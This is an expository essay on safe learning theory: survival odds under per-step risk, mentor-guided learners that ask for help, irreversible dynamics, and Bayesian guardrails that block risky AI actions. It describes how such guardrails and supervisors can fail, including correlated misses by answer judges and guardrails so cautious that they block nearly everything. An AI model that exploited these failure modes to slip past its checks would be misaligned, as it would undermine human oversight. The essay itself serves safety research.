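A learner can improve through its mistakes only if it survives them. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million risk of causing an irreparable harm at each step. Its chance of completing a million steps without one is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

Even a falling risk may not be low enough. Suppose the risk at step t is 1/(1,000 + t), which falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in a million over the first million steps. The chance of surviving T steps is then

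(1,000/1,001) × (1,001/1,002) × … = 1,000/(1,000 + T),

or about 0.1% for a million steps. Most online learning theory would count this learner as a success, because its average risk per step approaches zero. But a 99% chance of surviving a million steps requires the risks to add up to only about 1%, an average of one in 100 million per step.

### What trial and error would cost

In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a learner must take an unsafe action before it can rule that action out. Their learner repeats a task with a finite number of situations and sees a noisy cost after each action. An action is unsafe if its average cost exceeds a known threshold, or if it can lead to a situation where every action is unsafe.

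The difficulty of ruling out an action, κ, is 1/g² if its average cost exceeds the threshold by g. If the action is harmless in itself but leads with probability p to a situation with no safe action, κ is the combined difficulty of the actions available there, divided by p. For a family of simple problems, the learner must take the unsafe action at least

(κ/32) × ln(1/(2δ))

times on average. Here δ limits both the chance of failing to rule out an unsafe action and the chance of ruling out a safe one.

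With g = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the minimum is about seven times. If the action instead looks harmless but leads, once in a million times, to a situation with two actions that both exceed the threshold by 0.1, then κ is 200 million and the learner must take the original action at least 14 million times. By then it will have entered the dangerous situation about 14 times.

It needs several visits because the costs are noisy. If the danger were unmistakable, one visit would be enough, but that visit would take a million attempts on average, and an irreparable harm would end the learning there. The earlier attempts may give no warning because, as Zuo and colleagues point out, an unsafe action's costs can show no variation until the rare bad outcome occurs. Their algorithm limits the total excess cost but allows unsafe actions while it learns, which is reasonable only if the harms are bearable.

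### A learner that never sees the risk

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the learner gets its information from a *mentor*, such as a doctor supervising an AI doctor. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. This learner decides when it needs help, whereas in the Atari experiments a person watched every frame.

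Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, assuming that none has happened yet. The learner never observes these probabilities, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe occurred. Multiplying them over all T steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, and this product is what the learner tries to maximize. Its regret is

mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe,

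where both face the same situations. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of getting through and the learner has 97.9%, the regret is two percentage points. Plaut and colleagues want this total to approach zero as T grows, while the share of steps at which the learner asks also approaches zero.

The learner also needs some way to use advice about one situation in another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. Suppose the learner is in situation x but takes the action that the mentor would choose in situation x′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from the chance with the mentor's own choice for x by at most

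L × distance between x and x′,

where L is a constant. If L is 0.01 per millimetre and two tumours differ only by 0.1 millimetres in size, treating one as the mentor would treat the other adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

### The impossibility theorem

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps at which a learner asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the situations are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance.

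The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one risky action, and which action is safe varies independently from section to section. The risky action is harmless at the edges of its section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L/(2f). This shape satisfies local generalization, but the learner can't use advice about one section to infer which action is safe in another.

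Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and chooses the risky action about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11.25, so the chance of surviving them all is about exp(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

The number of sections can be neither too small nor too large. With 1,000, the learner could ask about each one. With a million, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that even a learner that always guessed wrong would have at least a 61% chance of survival. The proof works because, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, there is always a number of sections sufficiently larger than the number of questions and sufficiently smaller than the number of steps.

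### When the mentor's policy can be learned

The mentor in this construction follows a rule with no overall pattern, and the rule gets more complicated as T grows. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that an ordinary online learner could learn. A finite Littlestone dimension for the set is enough, because it limits how many mistakes an adversary can force. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. The earlier data-deletion rule meets only this second condition, and only if the amounts vary enough.

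The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. At other times, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. Before following that policy, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the action it recommends in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks the mentor if not.

The random questions limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the similarity check limits the risk of each departure. Suppose there are a million steps, each situation is described by one number between 0 and 1, and L = 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm asks at random on one step in ten, and also whenever the nearest relevant example is more than 0.0001 away. It then departs from the mentor about 100 times, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each time, so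 the total chance of catastrophe is at most about 1%.

If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table shows what these rates imply, again ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Numbers describing a situation | Steps at which the learner asks, out of a million | Extra risk over a million steps | Steps at which the learner asks, out of a trillion | Extra risk over a trillion steps |
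|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 52% | 27% |

A longer run has less total risk because the learner sets its similarity threshold according to the planned length of the run. A longer planned run has a stricter threshold, so the learner asks more questions in total. During any one run, the risk can still only accumulate.

The theorem is valuable mainly because it shows that safe learning is possible without any catastrophe to learn from. Its rates are discouraging, though. When ten numbers describe each situation, the extra risk falls to 0.1% only after about 10^63 steps, and the neglected factors can weaken the guarantee further. Describing the state of a computer or a patient could take far more than ten numbers.

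### Actions with lasting effects

Comparing the learner and mentor in the same situations hides some mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One leads permanently to "Heaven", where every step earns a high reward, and the other to "Hell", where every step earns a low one. A learner in Hell can do as well as anyone could there, so a comparison starting there would count it as successful.

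The 2025 paper therefore runs the learner and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards. A learner that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has regret of almost T, because it loses up to 1 in reward at nearly every step.

The main proof turns the earlier guarantee into one about reward. Suppose the learner's departures from the mentor's policy create a total risk r of ending up in worse situations than the mentor. This risk reduces the expected reward at each step by at most about r, so the loss over T steps is at most about rT. If r approaches zero as T grows, the average loss per step does too.

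When each situation is described by n numbers, the new algorithm asks roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions over T steps, and its expected total loss of reward grows at the same rate. For one number and a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions and a loss of up to 32,000 out of a possible million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Such a loss could mean that the learner always earns about 3% less, or that it has a 3% chance of losing everything at the start.

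Earlier guarantees for environments with irreversible effects assumed a finite number of situations, so a learner could eventually ask about every one. The new result allows infinitely many situations. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a lot of computation.

### Whether the mentor can help in practice

Regret measures the learner against the mentor, so a guarantee of low regret doesn't make the learner safe if the mentor is careless. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe at each step, a learner with no regret still has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists it may be better to avoid the application.

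People who supervise AI systems can fall far short of this standard, as Anthropic's paid testers did. The theory also assumes that the mentor's policy never changes, no matter how many questions the mentor has answered. In the one-number example, answering 100,000 questions at a minute each would take about ten months of full-time work, and a tired mentor might give worse advice.

A learner might try to correct its mentor. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that pays for experts' answers while learning how to correct them. Its guarantee applies to the running total of errors, including those made during this learning period. This is acceptable for ordinary prediction but doesn't rule out an early fatal error.

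The mentor's answer must also arrive before the learner acts. This is realistic for an agent about to run a database command, but often not for a car. Jiao and colleagues' collision score gave a median warning of 2.6 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 70 metres. A backup driver would have to understand the situation and respond within that time. If safe action must begin earlier, the learner has to recognise that it needs help before the danger is obvious.

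Similarity may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. The learner must measure perfectly how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about, though it doesn't need to know L or have a full description of each situation. The 2025 paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. The measured distance must also reflect differences in danger rather than appearance. Two commands can differ by a single character even though one deletes the current folder and the other deletes the whole disk.

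Better measures can sometimes deal with such cases. If the risk of cancer rose sharply once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 millimetres, the measure could treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as very different. But someone would already have to know about the jump, or the learner would have to ask for help with spots on both sides of it. Without local generalization or a substitute for it, any departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that avoiding catastrophe is then impossible even for some policies that are easy to learn.

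If no mentor is available, a learner can abstain from acting in unfamiliar situations, as Liaw and Plaut propose. Their method has to start near inputs where acting is safe. They show that if every input is far from the familiar ones, the learner cannot safely find out where acting would be beneficial.

### Blocking an action that might be harmful

A Bayesian detector can also avoid learning from harms by considering many theories of how the world works and calculating an action's risk under each. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members have different theories that all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If every member considers an action safe, the one who is right does too.

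Their *guardrail*, a check that can block an action, ranks the theories by their probability given the data. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if the chance of harm under any of the kept theories is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the true theory had probability w before any data arrived. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ × w, the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because the true theory generates the data, so the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. For w = 1/1,000 and δ = 5%, α must be below 1/20,000, which means the guardrail must let even very improbable theories block an action.

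The guardrail was tested in a game with ten options, in which an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended play. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10% risk per action. If all 25 actions in a game carried that risk, the chance of an explosion would be 93%. A guardrail therefore needs a limit on the total risk as well as on the risk of each action.

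A 2026 proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, uses a single AI predictor that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. Its target is the Bayesian average over all theories rather than the most cautious plausible one. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the odds of a specified harm with and without the release. The guardrail withholds the answer if

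ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is now the largest acceptable increase. With α = 0.1, each release can raise the odds by up to about 10%. If 100 such increases accumulated, they would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on individual releases doesn't control the total, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among them.

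### What the guardrail needs from its prior

The prior must give the true theory some weight. The 2026 proposal's prior covers every causal model that someone could express in language, mathematics or code, and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Covering so many models makes it more plausible that a correct one is included, but the correct model's weight may be tiny.

A small weight matters less if ordinary observations can distinguish the theories. Suppose the true theory starts at odds of one to a million against a single rival, and each relevant observation is twice as likely under the true theory as under the rival. It takes 20 such observations to reach even odds. No harm has to occur if these can be ordinary measurements, but 20 harms must occur if only harms distinguish the theories.

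Sometimes two theories predict everything observed so far equally well and differ only on whether an untried action is catastrophic. The evidence then leaves their relative weights unchanged, so the guardrail's decision depends on the prior. The average risk could be low enough to allow the action, while the more cautious 2024 rule might block it forever. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem. They say their theorem doesn't address whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

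They also want the prior and the selection of data to be neutral, so that nobody has chosen either to steer the system towards a harmful result. Withholding an answer must also be safer than giving one. Where doing nothing is dangerous, an agent needs a safe action to fall back on instead.

A good prior is useful only if the trained predictor comes close to the correct Bayesian estimates. The 2026 paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a predictor that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. Before training, some share of the possible predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. The limit is the largest of these shares multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase it. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, mainly because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards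 a predictor for the consequences of its answers. But it acknowledges that nobody can calculate either number directly.

In the paper's example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail makes 100 mistakes about each of them. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% probability, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't rely on independence, but shared errors are a serious concern. Lee and colleagues tested judges of chatbot answers and found that they often missed the same attacks. If one misunderstanding caused all 10,000 mistakes, the chance could be closer to 1%. The theorem also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, so it gives no miss rate for a harm detector.

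The 2024 paper suggests using a mentor to reduce excessive caution. The mentor could demonstrate a harmless action, which would provide the evidence the guardrail lacks without the system having to try the action itself. The mentor would still have to know that the action is harmless.
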